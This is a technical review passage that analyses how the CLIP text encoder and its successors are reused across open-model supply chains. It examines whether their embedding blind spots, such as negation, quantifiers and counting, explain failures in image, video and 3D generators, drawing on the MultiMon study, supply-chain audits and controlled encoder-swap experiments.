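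A more recent analysis by Hugging Face covers January to August 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. Some of those thirteen may be older, because Longpre and colleagues note that Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022. Developers keep downloading a small number of old models long after better ones have appeared, so a defect in one of them stays in use for a long time.

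The same analysis put 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads, compared with about half in the spring review. This difference does not show a sudden rise in concentration. The remaining 14.4% of 2.96 million models would be about 426,000 models with at least 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier with a stricter way of counting. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless Hugging Face removed a great many models, the two figures come from different ways of counting.

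OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 is one of the old models still in heavy use. A Hugging Face listing from 26 May 2026 shows 33 million downloads and says the model's repository, the folder that holds its files, last changed on 15 September 2023. Everyone who downloaded it between those dates got the same files. The 33 million covers only the previous 30 days, as Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. It counts requests for certain files, including requests that only ask for information about a file, and requests from automated programs count too. If a company runs a program on 1,000 machines that each check for the model once an hour, it adds 720,000 "downloads" in 30 days.

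Automated downloads can inflate a model's download count. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that the software package vLLM downloads automatically whenever its developers test new code, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else. To reduce such effects, their ranking counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks fourth, with 2.1% of downloads since 2020. This must understate its use considerably, since the rule excludes every download after the model's first year on the site.

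Download counts are just as likely to understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and run it for millions of customers. Cloud services also keep their own copies. A download count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of people who use a model.

Qwen's popularity on Hugging Face does not show that it has replaced CLIP as a text encoder. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's mid-2026 report as calling Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing models to fine-tune and deploy. The report counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, about half of the 300,000 that Alibaba claims, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, but their survey covers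 about 1,500 language models and leaves out embedding models and image generators. Download counts also don't distinguish someone who downloads Qwen2.5-VL to run HunyuanVideo 1.5 from someone who wants a chatbot. The evidence for Qwen as a shared encoder therefore comes from the inventory of generators and is still thin.

### Copies inside other models

Many people who use CLIP never download it from OpenAI's page. Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes a copy of CLIP's text encoder, and Hugging Face counts each download only toward Stable Diffusion.

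A second ranking by Longpre and colleagues covers only models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025. Two repositories with Stable Diffusion 1.5 account for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads in that group. The model dates from 2022, so these are new uploads of old files. A repository named "flux_text_encoders", which contains CLIP and T5 for use with FLUX, accounts for 1.2%, as does a repackaged version of Wan 2.1 that includes its encoders. Together, these four make up 5.9% of the group's downloads, none of which are counted on OpenAI's CLIP page.

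Longpre and colleagues trace downloads back to their origin by crediting a derived model's downloads to the model its developer adapted. This works for fine-tuned and compressed versions, but it does not split a generator into its parts, so the developer of a text encoder gets no credit when somebody downloads an image generator built around it.

Three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Quantized models, which store weights with fewer digits, rose from almost no downloads in 2022 to 12.2% of downloads in 2025. A quantized copy of an encoder will usually give nearly the same embeddings as the original, so large collisions should survive, but two prompts whose original embeddings differed only slightly might move closer together or further apart. Each copy also has its own files, so a later correction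 on OpenAI's page would not change them.

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, ran into the same difficulty with applications. Of the 3,859 applications they collected from Hugging Face, 2,008 listed the models they used and 1,851 did not. CLIP ViT-L/14 appeared in 60 of the lists and FLUX.1 [dev] in 64. Since FLUX.1 contains CLIP, between 64 and 124 of the 2,008 applications (3.2% to 6.2%) depended on CLIP, depending on how many listed both models. This range does not include any additional applications built on Stable Diffusion.

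### Chains of fine-tuned models

Ma and colleagues were mainly interested in a different kind of reuse, where a developer takes an existing model and trains it further. They started from the 2,975 models that the applications listed. A program read each model's Hugging Face page to find which model it came from and which others came from it, then did the same for every model it found. This produced family trees with 109,211 models in total.

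Most trees had no more than two generations of fine-tuning, although one chain had 40. Breadth was much more uneven than depth. Twenty-six root models had subtrees wider than 1,000 models. Together, 161 roots with subtrees wider than 100 models accounted for 98,436 models, or 90.1% of the total.

The 90.1% partly reflects how the researchers collected the data. If a search starts from a few thousand models and follows every descendant, a model with 5,000 descendants adds 5,000 entries to the total, while a model that nobody fine-tuned adds one, so large families are bound to dominate. The result also depends on developers stating which model they started from, and Ma and colleagues say they relied largely on these voluntary descriptions. The study does establish that several dozen models each have hundreds or thousands of known descendants.

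However, family trees based on fine-tuning miss the most important way text encoders are reused, which is as frozen components. Stable Diffusion contains a frozen CLIP encoder, so CLIP does not appear among its ancestors. Frozen reuse also exposes a system more directly to a component's defects, because each round of fine-tuning changes the weights and could weaken an old error or introduce a new one. After 40 generations of fine-tuning, little of the original's behaviour may remain.

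Tracing dependencies is much easier with ordinary software. Applications normally list the libraries they need, often with version numbers, and public databases record which versions have known vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues matched the two automatically and found 1,229 vulnerabilities, 1,152 of which already had a fix. For models, they had to search user discussions for 13 kinds of risk, such as privacy, toxicity and hallucination, and read the results by hand. Of the 3,919 candidates, 325 described real problems. None of the 13 categories specifically covers encoders that give different prompts the same embedding, and no public database lists such errors. A developer checking whether CLIP has a known problem with quantities would have to look in research papers.

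Longpre and colleagues report that models with published training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Without the training data, it is hard to tell whether a shared encoder or similar captions led two generators to make the same mistake.

### Models with known security problems

Wide reuse would be less worrying if developers avoided components once somebody had published a warning about them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tested whether developers do this after security warnings. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company had flagged in its public database by January 2026, then searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, for their exact names.

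Projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%), with 21,313 references across 5,040 projects. Another 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model. But a reference does not always mean that somebody relies on the model. The most frequently referenced one was a tiny imitation of Stable Diffusion with random weights, which Hugging Face provides for testing software.

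Nguyen and colleagues next looked at how developers use the models. They limited this part to non-test Python code, which left 1,156 files from 817 projects. One program turned each file into a graph of its operations, and another searched the graphs for the most common structures around the name of a flagged model. Developers typically passed the name straight to a function that downloads and loads the model. Some also switched on a setting that allows code from the model's repository to run on their computer. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its files were safe.

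This is good evidence that such checks are not standard practice, though it does not prove that nobody performs them. The search kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each software framework, so it could easily have missed a precaution taken by three or four projects. A company might also check its files with a separate tool before the program runs.

The flags cover three kinds of problem: files that can execute harmful code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's architecture that manipulate its output when a trigger appears, and unsafe operations that run while the model is working. The most widely used flagged model, apart from those for testing, is a sentiment classifier in Python's "pickle" format, which allows a file to run arbitrary commands when opened. These problems have little to do with the kind of defect that Tong and colleagues found in CLIP. An encoder that gives "a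 few cups" and "many cups" the same embedding would pass a scan for all three, because its files are safe to open.

The two kinds of defect also spread differently. A developer can remove the danger of a pickle file by saving the same weights in a safer format, but this does not change the embeddings, so any errors in them carry over to the new file.

Even for security problems, the study measured how many projects were exposed, not how many were harmed. It came closest to measuring transmission in its data on fine-tuning. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models to make 419 new ones, and the database had flagged 43 of those, or about 10%. That is not a reliable estimate of how often the problem passed on. The sentiment classifier had 24 derivatives, but only four had switched to the safer format, and nobody had scanned most of the 24. The true rate could be much higher, and some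 of the 43 may have acquired a problem that the original model did not have.

Six generators use CLIP, so an error in its embeddings could affect all six. However, if CLIP's embeddings miss a distinction, a system such as FLUX.1 may recover it from T5.

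## Tracing CLIP's errors into images, video and 3D scenes

Tong and colleagues built MultiMon, short for multimodal monitor, to find out whether near-collisions in CLIP reach finished products. The program searches for captions that a text encoder places too close together, then writes new prompts of the same kind.

### How MultiMon works

MultiMon's three steps are scraping, categorising and generating. Tong and colleagues illustrate them with the captions "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".

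To scrape pairs of sentences, MultiMon searched 616,767 captions from COCO and, separately, 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether language models recognise that one statement follows from another. It compares every sentence with every other, which for COCO means about 190 billion pairs. For each pair, it computes the similarity of the CLIP embeddings and a second similarity from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model trained only on text. MultiMon discards pairs with a DistilRoBERTa similarity above 0.7, because the two sentences may mean the same thing, and ranks the rest by CLIP similarity. A pair therefore ranks high if DistilRoBERTa separates the two sentences and CLIP hardly does. The search produced about 2.1 million pairs from COCO and 34,000 from SNLI without generating any images.

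If DistilRoBERTa also places two sentences with different meanings close together, MultiMon discards the pair, so it can miss a weakness that CLIP and DistilRoBERTa share.

In the categorising step, Tong and colleagues gave a language model the 150 top-ranked pairs, roughly as many as fitted into its input at the time. They prompted it to list general types of failure that matter visually and are specific enough for someone to produce more examples. From pairs like the one about cups, GPT-4 described a pattern called "quantifiers", in which the encoder fails to distinguish words such as "few", "some" and "many". The researchers ran the same prompt three times on each of three language models. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, Claude 1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8.

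GPT-4 might have learned about such weaknesses from its training data, so it was also prompted for failures without being shown any pairs. It produced only two of the 14 patterns, and its descriptions led to high-similarity captions 29.3% of the time. Most of the information therefore came from the scraped pairs.

In the last step, a language model reads one description and writes new pairs, 41 at a time. Given the description of quantifiers, it wrote pairs such as "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples". MultiMon counts a new pair as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. Of 82 new pairs about quantifiers, 98.7% passed, with an average similarity of 0.950.

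A developer can also focus the program on one subject by adding a line to the request. For self-driving cars, 74.6% of the new pairs passed the threshold, including "autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign" and "autonomous vehicle ignoring a stop sign". For Pokémon Go, a game released after both collections of sentences, 66.9% passed.

### Fourteen patterns in the encoder

The table gives the results for all 14 patterns. GPT-4 wrote every pair, but a different language model described the patterns for each of the last two columns. A dash means Claude did not find the pattern.

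| Pattern | Mean CLIP similarity (GPT-4's description) | Pairs above 0.88 (GPT-4's description) | Pairs above 0.88 (Claude's description) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.952 | 100% | 95.1% |
| Quantifiers (few, some, many) | 0.950 | 98.7% | 43.9% |
| Past, present or future | 0.924 | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Reversed roles | 0.928 | 91.5% | 98.6% |
| Absence or presence of an object | 0.933 | 91.5% | 96.1% |
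| Spatial relations | 0.930 | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| Subtle differences in meaning | 0.917 | 86.6% | 93.9% |
| Numbers | 0.906 | 72.0% | – |
| Near-synonyms | 0.887 | 65.9% | – |
| Intensity of an action | 0.887 | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Identity of the subject (gender, age) | 0.875 | 62.2% | 81.7% |
| Action or state | 0.854 | 41.5% | 59.8% |
| Attributes (colour, size) | 0.823 | 35.3% | – |
| Homonyms | 0.758 | 1.2% | 47.9% |

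Tong and colleagues summarise this as 12 patterns that gave high-similarity pairs at least half the time and 7 that did so at least three quarters of the time. These two counts are slightly inconsistent, but the difference is too small to matter. GPT-4's descriptions alone give 11 and 7, while the better description for each pattern gives 12 and 8.

Some patterns overlap, so the list contains fewer than 14 separate weaknesses. The examples for absence include "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds", which could equally well illustrate negation. Near-synonyms may not be a failure, since captions with nearly the same meaning should have similar embeddings.

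The low values for attributes and homonyms show that CLIP does not give a high similarity to every pair of related captions. The rates also depend heavily on the wording of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 wrote pairs from GPT-4's description of quantifiers, their average similarity was 0.743 and none passed the threshold, possibly because GPT-3.5 changed more of the other words. The 98.7% success rate therefore applies to the pairs that GPT-4 tends to write, and captions from real users could give a different figure.

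### From embeddings to pictures

To test downstream systems, Tong and colleagues generated 100 pairs of prompts with MultiMon and 100 with a baseline that drew COCO captions at random but otherwise followed the same steps. One baseline pair was "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall". For each pair, they randomly picked Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1, and generated one image per prompt.

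Two authors labelled all 400 images without knowing which group a pair came from. They saw one image at a time with both prompts and decided whether it matched the first prompt, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if either image was wrong. 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline pairs.

A pair of prompts counts as a failure if either image is wrong, so the error rate for single images lies between 40% and 80% for MultiMon's prompts. If errors in the two images are independent, it is about 55%, compared with 11% for the baseline. The observed failure rate of 80% for pairs is close to the 75% minimum for pairs with identical embeddings, although some images may have been wrong in unrelated ways. The reported totals combine images that matched the other prompt with images that matched neither.

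The labels leave some room for error, but far too little to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The annotators judged about 9% of MultiMon's pairs to be visually identical, meaning that both prompts could describe the same picture. Without those pairs, the failure rate would be between 78% and 88%, depending on how many of them had been counted as failures. Tong and colleagues also pooled the two annotators' labels and did not report how often the annotators agreed.

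The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. MultiMon's prompts specify exact numbers, missing objects and reversed roles, while most baseline prompts describe ordinary scenes. MultiMon's prompts may be harder for generators whatever encoder they use. A better control would compare pairs of the same kind, such as negations with high and with low CLIP similarity. If failures still rose with similarity in that comparison, the encoder would be a much more likely cause.

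Tong and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.88 by plotting failures against CLIP similarity. The failure rate rose fairly steadily with similarity and jumped at 0.88, where about 65% of pairs failed. If the plot combined both groups, though, part of the rise reflects the difference between ordinary scenes and difficult ones. Because they chose the threshold after seeing these results, it would need a test on new pairs. They acknowledge that the threshold depends on the generator.

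The test also provides little evidence about shared failures. Each of the four systems received about 25 pairs from each group, and no pair went to more than one system. The claim that the same prompt fails in every system is based on examples the authors selected. The systems also do not all use the same encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, and Midjourney's encoder is unknown.

### Examples from video and 3D systems

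For video and 3D, Tong and colleagues present only selected examples. They ran both prompts of a pair through a system and chose an incorrect output. Shap-E, a text-to-3D system from OpenAI, produced eight chairs when prompted for a dining table with four. VideoFusion, an open text-to-video system, produced a spinning turbine for the prompt "a wind turbine at rest". Among the driving examples, one 3D scene showed a stop sign instead of a yield sign, and in one video a background car failed to stop at a red light.

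The wind turbine example shows why video needs its own tests. A photograph of a turbine looks the same whether it is turning or not, so an image generator could confuse "at rest" with "in motion" without anyone noticing. The example does not identify the cause of the error, which may be that CLIP gives the two phrases nearly the same embedding, or that VideoFusion learned from videos in which almost every turbine was turning.

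These examples show that such errors occur in both video and 3D. They include no failure rate and no comparison with ordinary prompts, so the 80% figure from the image test cannot be extended to either medium.

### The same prompts on systems with other encoders

If CLIP were the main cause of these failures, a generator with a different encoder should avoid most of them. Tong and colleagues tested this with 27 prompts from the figures in their paper's first version, such as "a shelf with few books", "a birthday cake with 7 candles" and "a woman proposing to a man". The failure rate was 70.8% for the T5-based DeepFloyd and 69.3% for OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which has a proprietary encoder.

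Neither percentage is a whole number of prompts out of 27, so the authors must have counted in some other way, perhaps with several images per prompt. The sample is small in any case. If 19 of 27 prompts had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 51% to 84%.

The prompts that succeeded do not show that changing the encoder helped. They were chosen because they had produced failures on CLIP-based systems, and a generator that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Without rerunning the prompts on the original systems, there is no way to tell how many successes came from the new encoder and how many from new random noise.

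CLIP's embeddings cannot explain the failures on DeepFloyd, which uses T5 as its text encoder. Tong and colleagues suggest that encoders may share blind spots because of the data they learned from. T5 learned from text alone, but people seldom mention what is missing from a scene, whether in captions or in other text. Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on T5 and found eight patterns, including negation and reversed roles. DeepFloyd may therefore have failed on "a cat chases a dog" because T5 gives that prompt and its opposite nearly the same embedding. Comparing the T5 embeddings of the 27 prompts with those of their opposites would be an easy way to check.

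These prompts may also be hard for any generator. To draw a kitchen without a refrigerator, a system must leave out something that appears in most of its training pictures of kitchens, and even a perfect encoder would not remove the tendency to include one. A few of the prompts are also hard for a human to judge, because it is not obvious what "a slightly tall building" or "a plane flying below the sky" should look like.

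The best evidence that encoders matter comes from the search on T5. Tong and colleagues report that two of its patterns, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, did not appear in CLIP. (CLIP's list also has a pattern for time, but it covers past, present and future, while T5's covers times of day such as sunrise and midnight.) Their paper shows prompts from these two patterns that fail on DeepFloyd but succeed on Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP-type encoders, so these prompts are not hard for every generator.

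But these too are selected examples, and the two systems differ in much more than their encoders. If each system failed independently on half of a set of prompts, a quarter of the set would fail only on DeepFloyd by chance. A convincing test would run all the T5-derived and CLIP-derived prompts on both systems, then check whether each system fails more often on the prompts from its own encoder. Some of the failures may be inherited, but the existing results give little reason to attribute most of the 80% to CLIP.

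### Which patterns persist in newer generators

Newer systems provide a rough further test, because many have replaced CLIP with a language model. Recent benchmarks measure five of MultiMon's patterns: negation, absence, attributes, spatial relations and numbers. They concentrate on negation, counting and spatial relations, the three problems that the survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) covers.

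Two 2025 papers also test for reversed roles. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* introduced RoleBench, which covers ten actions with prompts such as "mouse chasing cat", and *FineGRAIN* includes the example of a unicorn riding a man. These papers show that researchers still regarded role reversal as a problem in 2025, but not how often the newest systems fail. The benchmarks discussed below do not separately measure the other eight patterns, including quantifiers, so we don't know from them whether newer systems still fail on the original example of few and many cups.

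#### Negation

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared images generated from matched pairs of prompts, one including something and the other excluding it. Nine annotators judged a sample from FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, neither of which uses CLIP or T5 to encode text. In 87.3% of the sampled images where something should have been absent, it was still visible. Agreement among the annotators was limited, and the prompts included forms such as "unlit" and "hidden from view" as well as plain "no" and "without".

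For other systems, Gautam and colleagues used an automatic score that measures how much less confidently three image-recognition models detect a thing when the prompt excludes it. A perfect generator would score 1. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while three open systems averaged 0.027. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did about as well as GPT-Image-1.5, and Midjourney 7 did no better than the open systems. The absolute scores are too low, since annotators found clear successes in 6.2% of a sample where the automatic method found 0.5%. The ranking may also be out of date, because *GenOlympiad* (2026) cites two newer OpenAI models, GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5.

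In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested ten open generators, and a variant of one, on negated attributes and relations such as "a non-red cup". A requested colour appeared correctly in 85.0% of images, but prompts that ruled out a colour succeeded only 31.3% of the time. For 41.5% of the failed requirements across all prompts, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

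Their results also show how a weak generator can appear good at negation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 satisfied 44.1% of prompts with a single negated requirement, compared with 29.0% for the much newer FLUX.2 [klein]. But it satisfied only 36.1% of prompts with a single positive requirement, compared with 72.8% for FLUX.2 [klein]. A generator that often gets the colour wrong will avoid a forbidden colour by accident. As generators get better at drawing what a prompt mentions, they may become more likely to draw what it rules out.

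For colour, the two success rates add up to 116.3%. If the positive and negated prompts match one to one, the total variation distance between the generators' output distributions for "red" and "non-red" is at least 0.16 on average, so at least some of the encoders pass on part of the difference between the prompts. For "near" and "far", the rates were 45.8% and 43.2%. Even a generator that treats both prompts the same could produce these rates, because they add up to less than 100%.

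#### Spatial relations

Image generators have become considerably better at simple spatial relations. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports scores on the position category of GenEval, a widely used test that checks images with an object detector. FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0.22 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.34, while Qwen-Image scored 0.76 and Nucleus-Image itself 0.85. The two lowest-scoring systems use CLIP and T5, which fits the idea that better encoders help. But Qwen-Image also has a different generator and different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect.

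GenEval may even understate the progress. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's checker had marked wrong and accepted 190 of them. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but with this much disagreement, small differences between high scores are meaningless.

Image models still fail often on harder spatial tests. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026), models placed objects correctly 63.0% to 64.5% of the time when "left", "right", "front" and "back" referred to the camera's view. When the words referred to the orientation of another object in the scene, accuracy was 36.4% to 46.5%. GPT-Image-1 scored 60.5 out of 100 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored 61.7 on the ten kinds of spatial task in *Everything in Its Place* (2026).

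#### Numbers

*Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested counting with a method that distinguishes generators that follow a requested number loosely from those that ignore it. Yue and Vance kept the object and the starting noise the same, changed only the number in the prompt, and had people count the objects without knowing what number the prompt asked for. Among pairs of images whose counts differed, they calculated how often the image with the larger requested number had more objects. A generator that ignored the number would score 0.5, and one that always produced more objects for the larger number would score 1.

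| System | Encoders | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Exact count, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | two CLIP-type encoders | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP-type, T5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | T5, pooled CLIP | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

SDXL, one of the four systems in MultiMon's image test, uses only CLIP-type encoders. It scored 0.89 for small numbers, which means that these numbers do affect the picture, even if the exact count is often wrong. For larger numbers, the two systems with Qwen encoders did best. Yue and Vance estimate that someone who follows the number only roughly would score between 0.72 and 0.80, which is about what these two systems scored. Most differences between individual systems are uncertain because each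 was tested on only 16 kinds of object.

In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for a newer encoder. Their score is 1 minus the relative counting error, with a minimum of 0. When prompts asked for 1 to 25 objects of one kind, SDXL scored 0.553 and FLUX.2 [dev], which uses Mistral Small 3, scored 0.560. For 76 to 100 objects, the scores were 0.076 and 0.081. Half of the prompts asked for features such as blur or overlapping objects, and the score relies on detectors, which Yue and Vance found can miss many objects in a crowd. These similar scores may therefore hide a real difference.

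Wadhwa and colleagues also propose a reason for missing objects that has nothing to do with text. Suppose an image has room for $M$ distinguishable objects and the generator places $n$ of them at random. Objects that land in the same place merge, and the expected number lost is approximately

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}.$$

If an image has room for 100 objects, the model predicts that a request for 5 will lose about 0.1 objects on average, and a request for 30 will lose about 4. Consistent with this, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 and 0.32 for the other two layouts. The model does not account for generators sometimes drawing too many objects.

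Yue and Vance looked for the point where Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium loses information about large numbers. They trained a linear model to read the number from the pooled CLIP embedding and tested it on number words it had not seen. It correctly ordered 89% of pairs of large numbers and 98% of pairs of small ones. The embedding therefore contains usable information about large numbers, but the images did not follow them. When the researchers gave the CLIP-type encoders one number and T5 another, the generator responded to small numbers from either source but did not respond to large ones from either.

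The generator can draw large groups. When Yue and Vance started from a noisy grid with the right number of objects, the final image had exactly that number 59% of the time, compared with 4% when the number appeared only in the prompt. For large counts, this system therefore fails mainly after encoding, in how the generator uses the number it receives.

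## Experiments that change the encoder and hold the rest fixed

A more direct way to find the source of an error is to train the same generator several times on the same data, with a different text encoder each time. If the error is much rarer with one encoder than with another, the choice of encoder is very probably the reason, because nothing else has changed apart from chance.

Tracing failures back through the encoder cannot establish that the encoder caused them, because the prompts that Tong and colleagues selected may be hard to draw with any encoder. A controlled swap changes only the encoder and gives every version of the generator the same prompts, so a hard prompt is hard for all of them. The versions also share a generator design and training data, unlike finished systems such as DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL.

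Even a controlled swap replaces the whole encoder, including its vocabulary, size and token limit, so a better score does not show which of these mattered. An error that persists after the swap could still come from the encoder, if all the encoders tested represent the relevant distinction equally badly. The most informative result is therefore one type of error changing much more than the others.

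### Twelve encoders with one generator

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained 27 versions of a generator with the design of Stable Diffusion 2. They used 12 encoders: a CLIP model, T5-XXL, seven large language models and three embedding models (language models fine-tuned to represent the meaning of a text). They trained every version for 800,000 steps on the same 46 million captioned images. They added only a linear layer to convert each encoder's vectors to the same number of dimensions.

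One version took 32 processors about a week. This cost is the reason Li and colleagues built a text-only benchmark for choosing GRAN-TED's encoder.

Wang and colleagues used the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, each labelled with the skills it requires. All versions started from the same noise and used the same guidance weight. GPT-4o scored how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. The table gives selected results. "Differentiation" means telling apart objects of the same kind, such as two cats of different colours, and "universality" covers words such as "all" and "every".

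| Skill | CLIP | T5-XXL | Mistral-7B, last layer | Mistral-7B, all layers | bge-Gemma2, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.837 | 0.846 |
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.665 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Actions | 0.655 | 0.782 | 0.711 | 0.802 | 0.821 |
| Parts | 0.594 | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
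| Comparison | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.556 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
| Differentiation | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.744 |
| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| Universality | 0.632 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.810 |
| All prompts | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

Replacing CLIP with T5 raised the score for every skill, but by very different amounts. The gain was 0.078 for scene, 0.195 for comparison and 0.250 for differentiation. For negation it was 0.119, the same as the average gain across all prompts.

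By contrast, replacing T5 with bge-Gemma2, an embedding model based on Google's Gemma 2, raised the negation score by 0.113, more than any other skill's score and over twice the overall gain of 0.048. Such a selective change points to the encoder, though negation is still bge-Gemma2's weakest skill.

CLIP may have been at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to meaning. It cuts off text beyond its token limit, and the researchers had a language model lengthen the test prompts to match their detailed training captions. They list this limit and CLIP's small size among the likely reasons for its low scores. They also report random variation of up to 0.003 in the scores, but this does not measure how much the result would change if they trained the same version twice.

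The most surprising result concerns language models. Developers usually take the vectors from an encoder's last layer, and when Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen2, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, all four did worse than T5. With Mistral, a middle layer scored 0.725 overall, compared with 0.675 for the last. The best method was to rescale the vectors from every layer to a similar size and then average them. If $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $k$, and there are $K$ layers, the generator receives

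$$e_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{norm}\left(h_i^{(k)}\right).$$

This raised Mistral's score to 0.769, above T5's. Without the rescaling, the average scored 0.731. The same treatment raised T5's score by only 0.006.

Mistral's weights were identical in all these versions, but differentiation rose from 0.526 to 0.706, so the model already contained the information and the generator used it badly in the form it took in the last layer. This kind of error depends on which layers the downstream developer chooses to use, so two systems built on the same language model may not share it.

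A larger encoder improved overall performance but did not reliably reduce particular errors. With last-layer embeddings, the negation score rose from 0.442 to 0.544 between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The score did not change between the small and large versions of Qwen2.

### Why other comparisons rank the encoders differently

Two other controlled comparisons produced different rankings. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested three encoders: the company's own CLIP, its own language model, and T5-XXL. CLIP came first or joint first on five of six benchmarks. The language model scored highest on the sixth, GenEval, with 0.726 to CLIP's 0.704. T5 came last on all six, although the model trained with it had the lowest error on the training task.

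*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, compared newer encoders. The T5Gemma models, which combine T5's encoder-decoder structure with Google's Gemma language models, performed best overall. They were ahead of FG-CLIP 2, a recent CLIP-type encoder, and of Qwen3 and its vision-language version.

| | Stable Diffusion 2 design | DiT-Air | i1 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator parameters | 870 million | 321 million | 890 million |
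| CLIP-type encoder | ViT-H/14, 354 million parameters | Apple's own, 335 million parameters | FG-CLIP 2 |
| Other encoders | T5-XXL, language models up to 9 billion parameters | T5-XXL, Apple's 2.8-billion-parameter language model | T5Gemma, T5Gemma2, Qwen3, Qwen3-VL |
| Training images | 46 million | 1.5 billion | 168 million |
| Main tests | GenAI-Bench | GenEval, T2I-CompBench, CLIPScore, PickScore, realism, aesthetics | long prompts, general prompts, lettering |
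| Best encoder | bge-Gemma2, all layers | CLIP on most measures | T5Gemma |

Encoder size does not explain the disagreement. T5-XXL is 13 to 14 times as large as the CLIP encoder in each of the first two comparisons, but it performed better in one and worse in the other. Zeng and colleagues also found that the 9-billion-parameter T5Gemma was not necessarily better than the 2-billion-parameter one.

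The choice of measures explains part of CLIP's advantage over the language model. CLIPScore and PickScore both use CLIP-type models to judge images, so they may favour a generator that uses CLIP embeddings and miss the errors that CLIP misses. Excluding these two measures, CLIP's clearest win is on T2I-CompBench, a test of attributes and relations, where it scored 51.4 against 48.6 for the language model's last layer. When Chen and colleagues combined two earlier layers instead, the language model scored 50.7. They suggest that later layers specialise in predicting the next word at the expense of broader meaning.

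None of this explains why T5 did so badly in Apple's tests. Apple's CLIP may be a better encoder than the released models, since the company trained it on its own data. It also encodes each word using later words as well as earlier ones, but that is not why it beat T5, because a version restricted to earlier words still scored 0.683 on GenEval, compared with T5's 0.653.

Caption length could matter more than any of these differences. Zeng and colleagues trained a generator only on long captions, and it scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts. When a language model expanded those prompts into paragraphs, the score rose to 0.73 with the same encoder and generator. The three encoders in the Apple comparison differed by only 0.07 on this benchmark. An encoder can therefore look poor because the test prompts do not resemble the training captions.

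Finally, the generators process text differently. In Wang and colleagues' design, the embeddings pass through one linear layer before entering the generator. DiT-Air puts text and image tokens into a single sequence, so every layer of the generator processes the text further. This may be why Apple's language model beat T5 on all six benchmarks even with embeddings from its last layer, but it is hard to be sure because the language models also differ.

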